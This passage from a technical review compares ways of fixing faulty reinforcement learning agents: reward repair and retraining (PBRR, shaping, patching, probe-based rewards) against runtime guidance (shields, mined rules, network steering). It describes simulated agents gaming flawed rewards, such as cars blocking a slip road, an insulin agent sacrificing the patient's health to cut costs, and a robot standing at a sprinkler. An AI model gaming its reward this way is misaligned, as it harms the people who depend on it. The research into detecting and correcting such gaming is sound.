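Many studies of explanations don't attempt a repair. Some ask people how helpful an explanation seems, which can be misleading. In the Diplomacy study, three developers of the game environment rated hypotheses that a language model had written after reading summaries of the games. They rated 90 percent of these hypotheses helpful, a higher share than for any other kind. Yan and colleagues then gave each hypothesis to other language models and asked them to tell early training samples from late ones. Only 21 percent of the hypotheses from summaries significantly improved the answers, compared with 90 percent of those from groups of features. When 32 people tried a similar task, ten of the 18 hypotheses tested made them less accurate. With only 277 responses in all, the result for any single hypothesis is rough.

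A common automatic test measures *fidelity*, or how well an explanation matches the agent. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers remove the features or moments the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. A drop shows that the agent depends on them, but not whether that dependence is a fault.

Correctly predicting what an agent will do may not show which repair it needs, either. "It heads for the pit" correctly predicts Jueng's grid agent both when it had a learning fault and when it had a reward fault, and those faults need different repairs. Predictions can also be hard to make even with a good explanation. Olson and colleagues chose not to test people's predictions because, in earlier work with a real-time strategy game, people who had explanations sometimes predicted an agent's actions worse than chance.

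Rachum and colleagues propose to close this gap with a benchmark called EvalXRL, which would score an explanation method by how well an agent works after a repair based on it. A language model that writes code would take the engineer's place. It would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly to test its ideas, and then submit a repair. The repair score is

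(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where each P is the performance of one version of the agent. If the broken agent scores 20, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 60, the repair score is 0.5. The main score stays between 0 and 1, but they would also report the raw value, because a repair can leave an agent worse than before. The scoring would run on a separate copy of the environment that the coder cannot change. This is essential for a reward fault, since a good repair can look like a loss under the faulty reward.

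The planned faults vary widely. A traffic-light controller has a reward fault that lets it score well by switching the lights back and forth while the queues grow. A data-centre cooling system has a shift fault, because it trained on summer weather but has to work in winter. In another version of this system, the temperature sensor reads 5°C too high.

In a treasure hunt on a six-by-six grid, four more faults can each make the agent collect small treasures worth 1 when it should go for large ones worth 10. The reward for a large treasure may be set to 1.5 instead of 10, or training may clip all rewards so that large and small treasures count the same. A badly chosen penalty per step can make hovering near small treasures more rewarding than going for large ones. Finally, the discount factor may be 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth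 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 times as much, so the agent takes the small one. Video clips of these agents could look much alike, although each fault needs a different correction. A reward decomposition might expose the 1.5 quickly, but the discount factor is not a term of the reward.

Each method would have to beat a control in which the coder gets no explanation and works only from the source code, the weights and the environment, because a capable coder might find many of the faults that way. In a second control, which Rachum and colleagues call the cheat oracle, the coder gets a plain description of the fault. They expect that even a coder who knows the fault will not always repair it perfectly. Every combination of fault and method would run at least six times.

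They also predict that for at least one fault, some explanation method will make the repair worse than having no explanation. This could happen when a method confidently reports a real symptom rather than the cause, and the coder tries to fix the symptom. The parcel robot putting parcels down, for example, was a symptom of the bonus for lifting. The worry has some precedent. In ALMANACS, an earlier test that Rachum and colleagues cite, language models used explanations to predict behaviour, and no explanation method did better than having none.

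EvalXRL is a design and has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues leave the pilot to a follow-up paper. They acknowledge that explanations that help a language model may not help a person, and that planted faults may differ from those in deployed agents. The coder can retrain the agent, so a high score would not show that the same explanation helps an operator who can only override a frozen policy.

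## The case for changing the reward and retraining

An agent trained on a faulty reward is good at the wrong task, so if a guide blocks one action, the agent takes the next best route to the same unwanted result. In one of the simulated tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a fleet of self-driving cars earns reward for the average speed of all vehicles on a motorway. The fleet learns to block the slip road, because traffic already on the motorway moves faster when nobody can join it. If the operators forbade the cars to stop there, the policy would still favour actions that keep other drivers off the motorway, and crawling along the slip road might work almost as well. The operators would then need a rule against crawling, and probably further rules for other ways of blocking the road.

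Some faults can't be fixed by forbidding a single action. In another of the tasks, an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient over 5,760 steps, and its reward puts the cost of treatment first. The trained agent sacrifices the patient's health to keep costs low. A guide would have to correct dose after dose, so it would need to know the right dose each time. Anyone who could build such a guide could run it in place of the policy.

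Retraining on a better reward removes the agent's incentive to block the road, so it also covers ways of doing so that nobody thought to list. The retrained agent can also take the correction into account when it plans, as Kalweit and colleagues' agent did once its training included the ban.

This argument assumes that somebody can find a better reward and that it won't introduce new faults, though some patches have done so. Retraining may also be impractical in a system such as a live mobile network. Finding the better reward is the harder part, but researchers have begun to automate it.

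### Shaping cannot repair a wrong reward

Potential-based shaping left the parcel robot's best policy as it was, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in general. The designer gives each state s a potential φ(s) and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

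The potentials in between cancel because γφ(s₁), for instance, is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets φ to zero wherever an episode ends, only −φ(s₀) remains. The return of every run from the same starting state then changes by the same amount, so the same run is still best.

Jueng's grid shows how this could help when the pit gives +5 and the agent rarely gets far enough to find the better goal. Suppose φ counts how many steps closer to the goal the agent is than when it started. The first three steps towards the pit also lead towards the goal, so they add rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Falling into the pit then subtracts 3. Discounted to the start, the added rewards and the loss are both 2.57, so they cancel out and the walk to the pit is still worth about 4.0. But falling in now gives an immediate reward of 2 instead of 5, and each step towards the goal is rewarded straight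 away. Jueng did not try this, but an agent with a learning fault needs this kind of help.

With +20 in the pit, walking there is worth 10.48 more than walking to the goal, and no choice of φ can change that gap. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that an added reward without this form will change the best policy in at least some environments. Repairing a wrong reward requires this riskier kind of correction, because the repair has to change which behaviour scores best.

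Designers can also let a program learn the shaping. *UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) starts from an explanation of the mistakes that keep a trained agent from being optimal. An inner loop trains a policy on a shaped reward, under constraints drawn from that explanation. An outer loop adjusts the shaping until the resulting policy scores as well as possible on the original reward. Liu and Zhu report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots. But because the method judges policies by the original reward, it can correct faults in learning but not faults in that reward. Applied to the parcel robot, it would search for a way of looping that scores higher.

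### Learning the correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do start from a wrong reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns the correction g from judgements about which of two runs is better. It also needs a *reference policy*, which might be an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. At the start g is zero, and each round has four steps:

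1. The program trains a policy on R + g.
2. It records k runs of that policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. A judge compares every run of the one with every run of the other, which gives k² preferences.
4. The program fits a new neural network for g to all the preferences collected so far.

The reference policy supplies different behaviour to compare with the trained policy's, which matters a great deal when the flawed reward produces bad behaviour. In one test task, an agent should water tomatoes in a grid world by visiting them, but the flawed reward also gives it credit for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. A rival method, residual reward modelling, also learns a correction, but it compares the trained policy's runs only with each other. All those runs headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed three tomatoes on the way, so the method kept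 raising the reward around those three tomatoes and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

To learn from a preference, PBRR needs a formula for how likely the judge is to prefer one run to another. It uses the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(return of τ₁ − return of τ₂)).

Two equally good runs each win half the time, and a run that is better by 2 wins 88 percent of the time. The program chooses g to make this loss as small as possible:

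L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

The preference term, L_pref, is small when R + g assigns high probability to the judge's stated preferences. This term would be enough on its own with unlimited data, but when data is limited, many corrections fit the same preferences, and the other two terms determine which one is selected.

L⁺ applies to pairs of runs that the original reward already ranked as the judge did. It averages g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over those pairs, where g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run τ, so it keeps the correction close to zero. This assumes that a reward that ranks two runs correctly is also right about their steps. That won't always hold, but the term protects the parts of the reward that seem to work.

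L⁻ applies to pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and it averages g(τ)² for the preferred run alone. It therefore penalises raising the better run's return but not lowering the worse run's. In the parcel robot example, the loop returns 5.263 and a straight delivery returns 4.645, so under the original reward the model predicts only a 35 percent chance that a judge will prefer the delivery. Subtracting 2 from the loop's return raises this to 80 percent, and so does adding 2 to the delivery's. But adding 2 to the delivery's return increases the penalty by 4λ₂, so the program lowers the loop's return instead. Both L⁺ and L⁻ penalise only the total correction along a run, so g can still raise the reward for one step and lower it for another without penalty if the two changes cancel out.

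A preference for lowering rewards suits a reward that is too high in some situations, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such rewards. It also keeps the agent exploring. When they left out L⁺ and L⁻ in the tomato world, the reference policy won most of the early comparisons, and the program gave high rewards to whatever that policy did. The agent copied that policy and ignored the tomatoes it never visits. If g only lowers the reward for the sprinkler, the tomatoes that neither policy has watered keep their original reward, and the agent goes to find them.

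The two extra terms each have a weight of 10 divided by the number of pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The weights shrink as such pairs accumulate, so g can then raise rewards as well, in case the original reward is too low somewhere.

### How well the repair works

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks that researchers already used to study reward hacking.

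| Task | What the flawed reward leads to | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | The agent stands at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Self-driving cars block the slip road | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | The agent saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
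| Pandemic lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | Imitates measures that governments took | 6,241 |

They compared it with two methods that learn a whole reward from preferences, two versions of residual reward modelling, and one method that trains on the flawed reward but penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy. They scored every policy by the true reward.

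After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every other method in three of the tasks, and on the motorway it was level with a method that learned its reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every other method in every task, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four. In a further check with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each other method in at least one round in every task except the motorway. This is a lenient standard because there were several rounds to choose from, but no other method was significantly better than PBRR at any point after the first batch of preferences.

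The failures of the other methods support keeping a flawed reward and correcting it. In the tomato world, one method that started from scratch was trained on 1,800 preferences, and in many of the pairs the better run had visited more tomatoes. The method learned to reward every entry into a tomato's cell, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent stayed at a single tomato, much as the parcel robot kept lifting the same parcel. The original designer had already got this part right, and a method that discards the designer's reward has to learn it again.

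These results depend on many preferences, all of which a program generated from the true reward with some random error added. If a person took one minute for each comparison in the pandemic task, a single round would take 104 hours. PBRR needs fewer preferences than competing methods, but still far more than a typical engineering team could collect by hand. Runs from a policy trained on the true reward also guided the choice of learning rates and network sizes, both for PBRR and for the other methods that learn from preferences. The comparison is therefore fair, but an operator with only a flawed reward would have to choose these settings some other way.

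Replacing PBRR's reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to the results, so how good that policy is apparently matters less than how different it is. The method also repaired rewards that were too low for good behaviour, although this took more preferences in the tomato world. Noise in the judgements matters more. Performance in the tomato world fell when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which would, for example, reduce a judge's accuracy on a pair from 90 to 75 percent. PBRR failed in the tomato world when they replaced the designer's reward with a random network, because it can only correct a reward that already contains some useful information about the task.

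A repaired reward may also work only for agents about as capable as the one used in the repair. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in the three larger tasks. But in the insulin task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, probably because the agent learned behaviour that no comparison had covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair, but that advice is hard to apply for a team that plans to move to a larger model.

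PBRR also has a proven but limited guarantee. Once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that the judge compares every possible pair of runs without error, based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. The simulated judge made errors and compared total rewards. Even when the guarantee holds, PBRR can stop too early. If the agent already beats the reference policy and also scores higher under the original reward, L⁺ discourages any further change, although a better option may exist that neither policy has tried.

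### Lowering a learned reward in places

PBRR needs an explicit reward to start from. Flywheel patching, the method of Malomgré and Simoens, instead corrects a fixed reward model learned from demonstrations. The model compresses each state into a short list of numbers, rebuilds the state from that list, and gives a high reward if the rebuilt state closely matches the original. Because it trained only on states from the demonstrations, it rebuilds familiar states well. But it may also rebuild some unfamiliar states well, so a robot that should walk might earn a high reward for an odd standing pose.

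A search program looks for states that earn a high reward, and a checker flags those that break a rule. For each flagged state, the program creates a patch with a centre c, a strength η and a width σ. If z is the compressed version of the current state, the patch contributes

η × exp(−‖z − c‖² / 2σ²).

A patch of strength 0.8 contributes 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 one width away and less than 0.01 three widths away. The program adds up the contributions of nearby patches, caps the total at 1 and multiplies it by a constant λ. It then subtracts the result from the original reward, stopping at zero. Before accepting a patch, the program checks that no demonstration state loses any reward. If one does, it shrinks the patch or discards it.

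Malomgré and Simoens tried this on five simulated robots. The checker flagged any state with a measurement outside the range seen in the demonstrations. The agents trained on the sum of the task reward and the patched reward. With patches, the average score rose from 3,974 to 4,816 for a four-legged robot called Ant, from 10,646 to 11,091 for HalfCheetah, and from 4,146 to 4,535 for Walker2d. The other two robots scored about the same as before.

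These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The results for Ant varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1,099 without patches and 594 with them, and there were only five runs of each. Malomgré and Simoens also picked the best-scoring version of the patches for each robot. When they tested one fixed setting, patching beat the unpatched reward for only two of the five robots, and for one of those by 4 points in 3,540. The score was also the task's own reward, on which the agents had trained, so a higher score shows that the patched reward was better for learning a goal the agents already had, but is little evidence that patching can repair a wrong goal.

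Their experiments with new rules are closer to a repair. Eight simulated walking robots shared a narrow corridor, and the operators wanted them to keep to the right, although the demonstrations showed no preference for either side. After patching, the robots were on the right 98 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Patches for keeping distance from other robots cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. In each comparison, the control robots had the same patches, but with their effect switched off, so the patches must have caused the change. A moderate version of the distance patches also raised the share of successful trips from 82 to 90 percent, perhaps because fewer collisions made the corridor more predictable.

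The side effects appeared when the patches were strong or badly placed. When the keep-right patches were strong enough for 96 percent compliance, none of the eight training runs reached a success rate of 50 percent. One set of patches for a swimming robot cut its score from 342 to 36, below the 78 it scored with no learned reward. These patches sat so close to the demonstrated behaviour that little of the reward was left. Allowing a margin around the demonstrations raised the score to 191.

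In another test, the limits on the Ant robot's speed, tilt and joint movement conflicted with both the demonstrations and the task, which rewarded moving forward even when the robot broke the limits. Patches raised its score from 2.89 to 5.22 but reduced the share of steps with a violation only from 88.4 to 80.2 percent. Most of these runs covered only about half of the planned training, so the figures are rough. A related analysis found two reasons why the patches did little to reduce violations. They noticeably lowered the reward on only about a fifth of the demonstration states that broke a limit. The unpatched task reward also still favoured breaking the limits, so a patch has to change whichever part of the reward creates that incentive.

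Malomgré and Simoens compare patches with "runtime enforcement" of the same rules, which checks the rule at every training step and lowers the reward when the agent breaks it. Despite the name, it never replaces an action, so both methods change the reward and retrain. For Ant, enforcement cut violations to below 2 percent, but the score fell to 1.72 with a graded penalty and to 0.20 with a strict one, where the robot hardly moved. In the corridor, at the same rate of 0.90 collisions per robot, throughput was 3.83 with the patches, 3.63 with the graded rule and 3.03 with the strict one. These results help an engineer choose between two ways of writing a penalty, but they don't show how either compares with overriding a frozen policy.

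### What explanations add

Both methods need a person or program to recognise bad behaviour. An explanation of the agent's decisions can help with that, but it may also show that the reward was never the problem. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that can only use concepts people understand, such as where an object is or how far apart two objects are. In Pong, a simple tennis game, this revealed that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the paddle's position is a good clue to where the ball is. The habit went unnoticed because it won points, but ordinary agents played much worse once the researchers hid the opponent.

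Changing the reward would not have helped, because points were the right thing to reward and an agent could win plenty of them by watching the opponent's paddle. The researchers instead removed that paddle from the concepts the agent could use and retrained it with the same reward, so that it had to follow the ball. The case supports retraining, but with a different input.

A machine can also give an explanation to the person who teaches it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that learns a reward by watching people carry a coffee cup across a table. If the cup passes close to a laptop in some demonstrations and far from it in others, the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person does not care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

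Their method measures how much each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the feature's variation when simulated demonstrators do or don't pay attention to it, and infers which features the person most likely neglected. The robot then names them ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. To learn the reward, the program relies on the new demonstrations for those features and on the old ones for everything else.

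Merker and colleagues studied the question with 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. They measured each reward's quality as a share of the range between the worst and best possible movements. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021, only about 2 percent of the range. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant.

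Most of that benefit seems to come from knowing how to use the new demonstrations. When the program treated old and new demonstrations alike, the reward got worse by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. People who heard "laptop" paid less attention to everything else, so their demonstrations were useful for learning about the laptop but misleading about the rest. When the program assumed in all three conditions that people had concentrated on the neglected feature, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. But without the question, the program would have had no good reason to rely on the new demonstrations for the laptop in particular. The question did not make the work feel significantly easier, and only five of the 12 people preferred it, the same number as preferred watching the robot first.

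The study also made the robot's job easier than it would be in practice, because the robot always named the right feature. The robot can also only ask about features that somebody has listed. The designers of the parcel robot never thought about people in the aisle, so they might not have listed "distance to people". If they had, a question about it would have exposed the gap before the robot pushed anyone.

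Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, go furthest and use the explanation itself as the reward. They trained a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims. Checking each claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, but a language model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is true. A *probe*, a small network trained on that activity, can detect this information. One pair of probes finds claims in the model's text and estimates which are false. The model then has to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim, and two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections. Those scores, combined with ratings for clarity and relevance, form the training reward.

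The larger model is still needed to produce the verdicts the probes learn from, but only once. After that, scoring a correction with a probe costs about a ninetieth as much. During training, the reward probes read the activity of the frozen original model, not the model being trained, which presumably makes it harder for the model to raise its score by changing its internal activity. The probes are also very simple, which Prasad and colleagues argue leaves less room for the errors that make learned rewards easy to exploit. A probe is still a proxy reward, though, and may score a false claim as true.

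The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model, but retraining accounts for only part of that. The retrained model's first drafts contributed 10 of the 58 points. The corrections contributed another 13, and 35 came from placing each correction in the text as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate. Those last 48 points require the probes to keep running after deployment, and the system picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without retraining, the original model made roughly 31 percent fewer false claims when the probes monitored it and it inserted its own corrections.

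## The case for guiding the agent at runtime

In the system that Prasad and colleagues built to reduce false claims, the parts that keep running after deployment contributed more than the new weights did. Many operators can't get new weights anyway. A company that bought its agent may have neither the simulator nor the training code. A team that has both still needs time to train and test a new policy, and until it's ready, the team must either leave the faulty agent running or shut it off. A runtime rule avoids this delay because it takes effect at the agent's next step.

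Rules also suit temporary instructions. A mobile operator that wants its network to stop serving one device for ten minutes won't retrain an agent for that, but it can apply a rule and remove it when the time is up.

People can also read rules. An engineer can judge "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" without knowing anything about the neural network behind the agent. If the agent does something odd, the engineer can check a log to see which rules applied, then delete one and keep the others. Restoring old weights is also quick if someone kept a copy, but it undoes everything the retraining improved.

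Above all, a rule with a narrow condition leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged, whereas retraining can change any of it. Engineers can therefore focus on checking the states where the rule applies and those it leads to.

Guiding an agent at runtime helps only if the operator has a good rule. Some rules come from written safety requirements. Researchers have also extracted rules from an agent's behavior, records of its past rewards, and other controllers that performed better.

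### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) starts from a safety requirement in temporal logic and a simplified model of what the environment can do. A program combines these into a game between the agent and the environment, then finds every state from which the agent can keep meeting the requirement whatever the environment does. A shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to such a state. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or check each action the agent chooses and replace any that is unsafe.

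Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner must never run out of charge away from its charger, and the model assumes that each move uses one or two units. From a spot three moves away, the cleaner might need six units to get back. If it has eight, one more move outwards could leave it with six units at a spot where it might need eight, so the shield blocks that move. With ten units, it could make the same move safely. The blocked move would not drain the battery itself, but the cleaner might then run out on the way back, and blocking moves only once it was down to its last unit would be too late to prevent that.

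The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If each move on a thick new carpet uses three units, the shield will let the cleaner go too far and get stranded. The sensors also have to report the state correctly, and the requirement has to match what the operators want.

A shield doesn't protect the agent's return, either. It looks ahead only to make sure the requirement is met, so the agent can still pursue a reward that the shield will later stop it from reaching, as Kalweit and colleagues' agent did with its filter.

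### Rules from the agent's own behaviour

LEGIBLE's rules start as descriptions of what the agent already does, so nobody has to write them by hand. An agent often acts sensibly in one situation but not in its mirror image, so a rule that describes what it does in the first can improve how it acts in the second.

To find such rules, Tappler and colleagues run the trained agent for 600 episodes and record every state and action. For each action, a rule-learning program derives positive rules from conditions that separate the states where the agent took that action from the states where it took another. It derives negative rules from conditions that separate the states where the action had the lowest Q-value from the states where the agent chose it. The program favours conditions on features that influenced the agent's decisions. A tool called LIME estimates this influence by varying the inputs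 and measuring how the decision changes. The method keeps only rules that are at least 90 percent accurate and apply at least 1 percent of the time.

One of the rules from Pac-Man was not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way. The next step uses the engineers' knowledge that a quarter turn changes nothing important in the game. The program turns the action and its conditions together, so "north" becomes "east" and "wall to the north" becomes "wall to the east". Further turns give the rules for south and west. In the driving tasks, the program extends a rule about one nearby car to the other cars in view, and adapts a rule about changing to the left lane for the right lane.

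The program then enforces each family of related rules separately, for 250 games of Pac-Man or 100 drives, and checks whether the average reward rises significantly. In two Pac-Man levels, it did for the family of rules about walls. The agents had learned to avoid walls in other directions only under extra conditions. One rule for going south had six such conditions, including where the nearest food was, and it did not keep the agent from walking into the wall unless all six were met.

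Finally, the program goes through the families that passed and keeps each one that raises the average score further. It kept two to five families on average, depending on the environment. The table compares the guided agents with the original ones and with agents trained for twice as long. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Environment | Original agent | Trained twice as long | Guided by rules |
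|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1023.6 | 1018.4 | 1268.9 |
| Pac-Man, small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1339.6 | 1371.4 | 1601.1 |
| Pac-Man, medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1050.2 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1590.5 | 1552.4 | 2013.6 |
| Pac-Man, original size, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1194.8 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
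| Merge | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

Guidance beat longer training in all eleven environments. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 273 percent, but the highway-fast scores in its table show a gain of 303 percent. In the original-size Pac-Man level, the rules added 423 points. Saving steps can't explain much of that gain, because the penalty for walking into a wall is only one point. The penalty for losing to a ghost is 500 points and the reward for finishing the level is 500, so the guided agent probably survived and finished more often.

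Doubling the training left the score slightly lower in four of the six Pac-Man levels, so those agents had little to gain from more training. The driving agents did improve with longer training, by 65 percent on the highway, and might have kept improving. The comparison is also slightly uneven because only the guided agents benefited from the engineers' knowledge of symmetry. Training on rotated copies of the games would have given the network the same knowledge, but Tappler and colleagues didn't try that.

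It's less clear that the driving agents improved because of symmetry. As a control, the researchers generated random rules of similar length, using feature values from the mined rules. In highway, highway-fast and merge, the random rules exposed more weaknesses than the symmetrical ones. In highway, 14 percent of the random rule sets raised the reward significantly, compared with 5 percent of the symmetrical sets, which is about how many can pass a test by chance at a significance threshold of 0.05. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not fit these tasks well, or that the agents' faults there have little to do with symmetry. They report no final scores for agents under the best random rules.

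The published scores may also be somewhat too high. The program keeps a family of rules when its measured average beats the previous best, and some averages are high by luck. Scoring the chosen rules on fresh episodes would remove this bias, but the paper doesn't report whether the final scores were measured that way. The bias hardly matters for original-size Pac-Man, where the gain is about eight times the standard error of the unguided score. At the intersection, the gain is less than twice the standard error, so selection alone might explain it.

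The rules can help explain an agent's behavior even if nobody enforces them. Agents trained with a different algorithm, PPO, chased ghosts recklessly, perhaps because they were less sensitive to whether a ghost was scared, and so safe to eat. In the small level, only 21 percent of the rules mined from these agents mentioned this, compared with 60 percent for the Q-learning agents. However, enforcing rules on PPO agents didn't work well, which limits the method because PPO is popular.

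### Steering a mobile network

A mobile network lacks the symmetry that makes it easy to rotate Pac-Man's world by 90 degrees. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) took its corrections from a record of what had followed each of the agent's actions.

Their agent divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among broadband traffic, small messages from many machines, and urgent traffic that must arrive quickly. It also picks one of three scheduling methods for each. Its reward is a weighted sum that rises with the broadband bit rate and the number of packets sent for the machines, and falls with the amount of urgent data waiting in the queue. The researchers used two agents with different reward weights, one set favouring a high bit rate and the other favouring short queues.

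The agent receives only a compressed version of the network's measurements, so an explanation of how it uses its inputs would mean little to an engineer. EXPLORA instead builds a graph of the agent's actions and their effects on the network. Each node is a complete action, such as 36 blocks for broadband, 3 for machines and 11 for urgent traffic, with a scheduling method for each. The node also stores the bit rates, packet counts and queue lengths that followed that action. An edge joins two actions if the agent took one straight after the other. Explanations from the graph take 2.3 seconds on average to produce, compared with 26 hours for SHAP, a standard method of scoring how much each input mattered.

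The same graph can steer the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the guide estimates its reward from the average measurements in its node and compares this with the average reward over the last 10 or 20 steps. If the estimate is lower, the guide looks up the actions that have previously followed the agent's last action. It executes the one with the highest expected reward if that reward is higher than the proposal's. A second strategy works the same way but picks the action with the highest bit rate.

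On an emulated network with the layout of a real one in Rome, steering raised the median bit rate by 4 percent and the tail of the distribution by 10 percent. The agents had an extra phase of online training in these runs, so their policies were not frozen throughout. Fiandrino and colleagues also considered shielding but preferred steering because network conditions change constantly. Their guide rarely replaced the same action more than three times, so in practice it did not ban any action.

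A third strategy is harder to understand. For the agent that favours short queues, the guide chose actions with a lower expected reward, and the longest queues became much shorter with little change in bit rate. The reward already penalised long queues, so one would expect these actions to lengthen them, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't. Perhaps the bit rate and packet terms still dominated the reward. If so, the reward's weights did not match what the operators wanted, and steering corrected a mild reward fault.

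One argument for steering is that retraining takes time. Fiandrino and colleagues spent two and a half months collecting data for the two agents, and training then took 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor. But a team that only wants to change the weights in the reward may not have to collect the data again. The reward is a sum of measurements already in the dataset, so the team could recalculate it and repeat only the training and the tests. If the new reward depended on something that nobody had recorded, the team would have to spend months collecting data again.

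The graph also has a weakness, because each node mixes everything that followed its action. An allocation that the agent mostly used in quiet periods will look good in busy ones. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the current state with similar past states.

SymbXRL replaces exact numbers with coarse descriptions. It records whether each measurement is rising, falling or constant, and which quarter of the usual values it falls in, so two states with slightly different numbers can count as alike. The guide looks up past states that resemble the current one and the reward the agent's action earned in each. If one of those actions earned more than the agent's proposed action is expected to earn, the guide executes that action instead, so every replacement is an action the agent has already taken in a similar situation.

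The researchers tested this on an agent that decides which of seven users a base station should serve at the same time. Serving users whose signals interfere wastes capacity, and the reward combines efficient use of the radio spectrum with fairness between users. Over ten test episodes, steering raised the median total reward by 11.76 percent. The steered agent more often served most or all of one group and more often left out a second group, which reduces interference between the two.

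Metis, an earlier method, gained only 0.07 percent on the same agent. But Metis is a weak baseline because it converts the agent's policy into a decision tree, and a tree that imitates the agent well should score about the same as the agent.

Another test used a temporary instruction not to serve user 6 for about 500 time steps. When the researchers removed user 6 from each of the agent's decisions, the total reward quickly fell below that of the unrestricted agent, because serving one user fewer used the spectrum less efficiently. The guide instead searched for similar past states in which the agent had left out user 6, and copied the choice that had produced the highest reward. It followed the instruction and scored higher than the unrestricted agent. Blocking part of a decision leaves in place other parts that no longer fit, and replacing the whole decision avoids this. But the guide was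 also improving the agent's other choices, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instruction itself reduced the reward.

Duttagupta and colleagues also steered agents that had trained for 68 or 115 episodes instead of 205. With the guide switched on a quarter of the way through the test, both agents ended with more reward than the fully trained agent had without it. Stopping at 68 episodes would have saved 13 hours and 41 minutes of training. The result also suggests that the guide was correcting a learning fault, since the agent could have learned to make the same choices with more training.

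### Whether new reward weights would have done as well

Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that "merely adjusting the reward function weights is insufficient" for getting the best actions from an agent. This would be a strong argument for guidance if it were true in general, but they based the conclusion on a different agent from the one they steered.

That agent divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, much like the one in EXPLORA. The researchers compared a version whose weights favour broadband with one whose weights favour urgent traffic. The version favouring urgent traffic kept the queue of urgent data only slightly shorter, so they inferred that changing the weights achieves little.

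There are other explanations. Both versions already kept the queue short, so there may have been little left to gain. Testing two sets of weights also reveals little about how a third might perform, and the published results cover only one pattern of traffic. Engineers can change a reward in other ways, such as by adding a term that penalises only the longest queues.

The steering results came from the agent that chooses among seven users, which nobody retrained with different weights. The paper tested two rewards on a different agent, without a guide, so it doesn't compare the two methods on the same agent. Fiandrino and colleagues shortened the longest queues by steering that other kind of agent, which suggests there was room for improvement, but they didn't retrain it with other weights for comparison either.

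A fair test would start with one faulty agent and one goal, such as delivering 99 percent of urgent data within a certain delay. One team would retrain the agent with several candidate rewards, and another would guide the original at runtime. Both teams would need the same measure of success, which should not be the reward that either version was trained on.

### Corrections from lost games and better controllers

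A guide that copies the agent's past choices can't correct a mistake that the agent always makes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, get round this by replaying games the agent lost. Their explanation method identifies the steps that mattered most, and they try different actions at those steps. If a changed action leads to a win, they store the state and the new action in a look-up table for the deployed agent.

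Such a table is easy to check but hard to generalise. It suits a game in which the same positions recur, whereas a car may never encounter exactly the same traffic twice. A rule has to cover situations that differ from the recorded failure but have the same cause.

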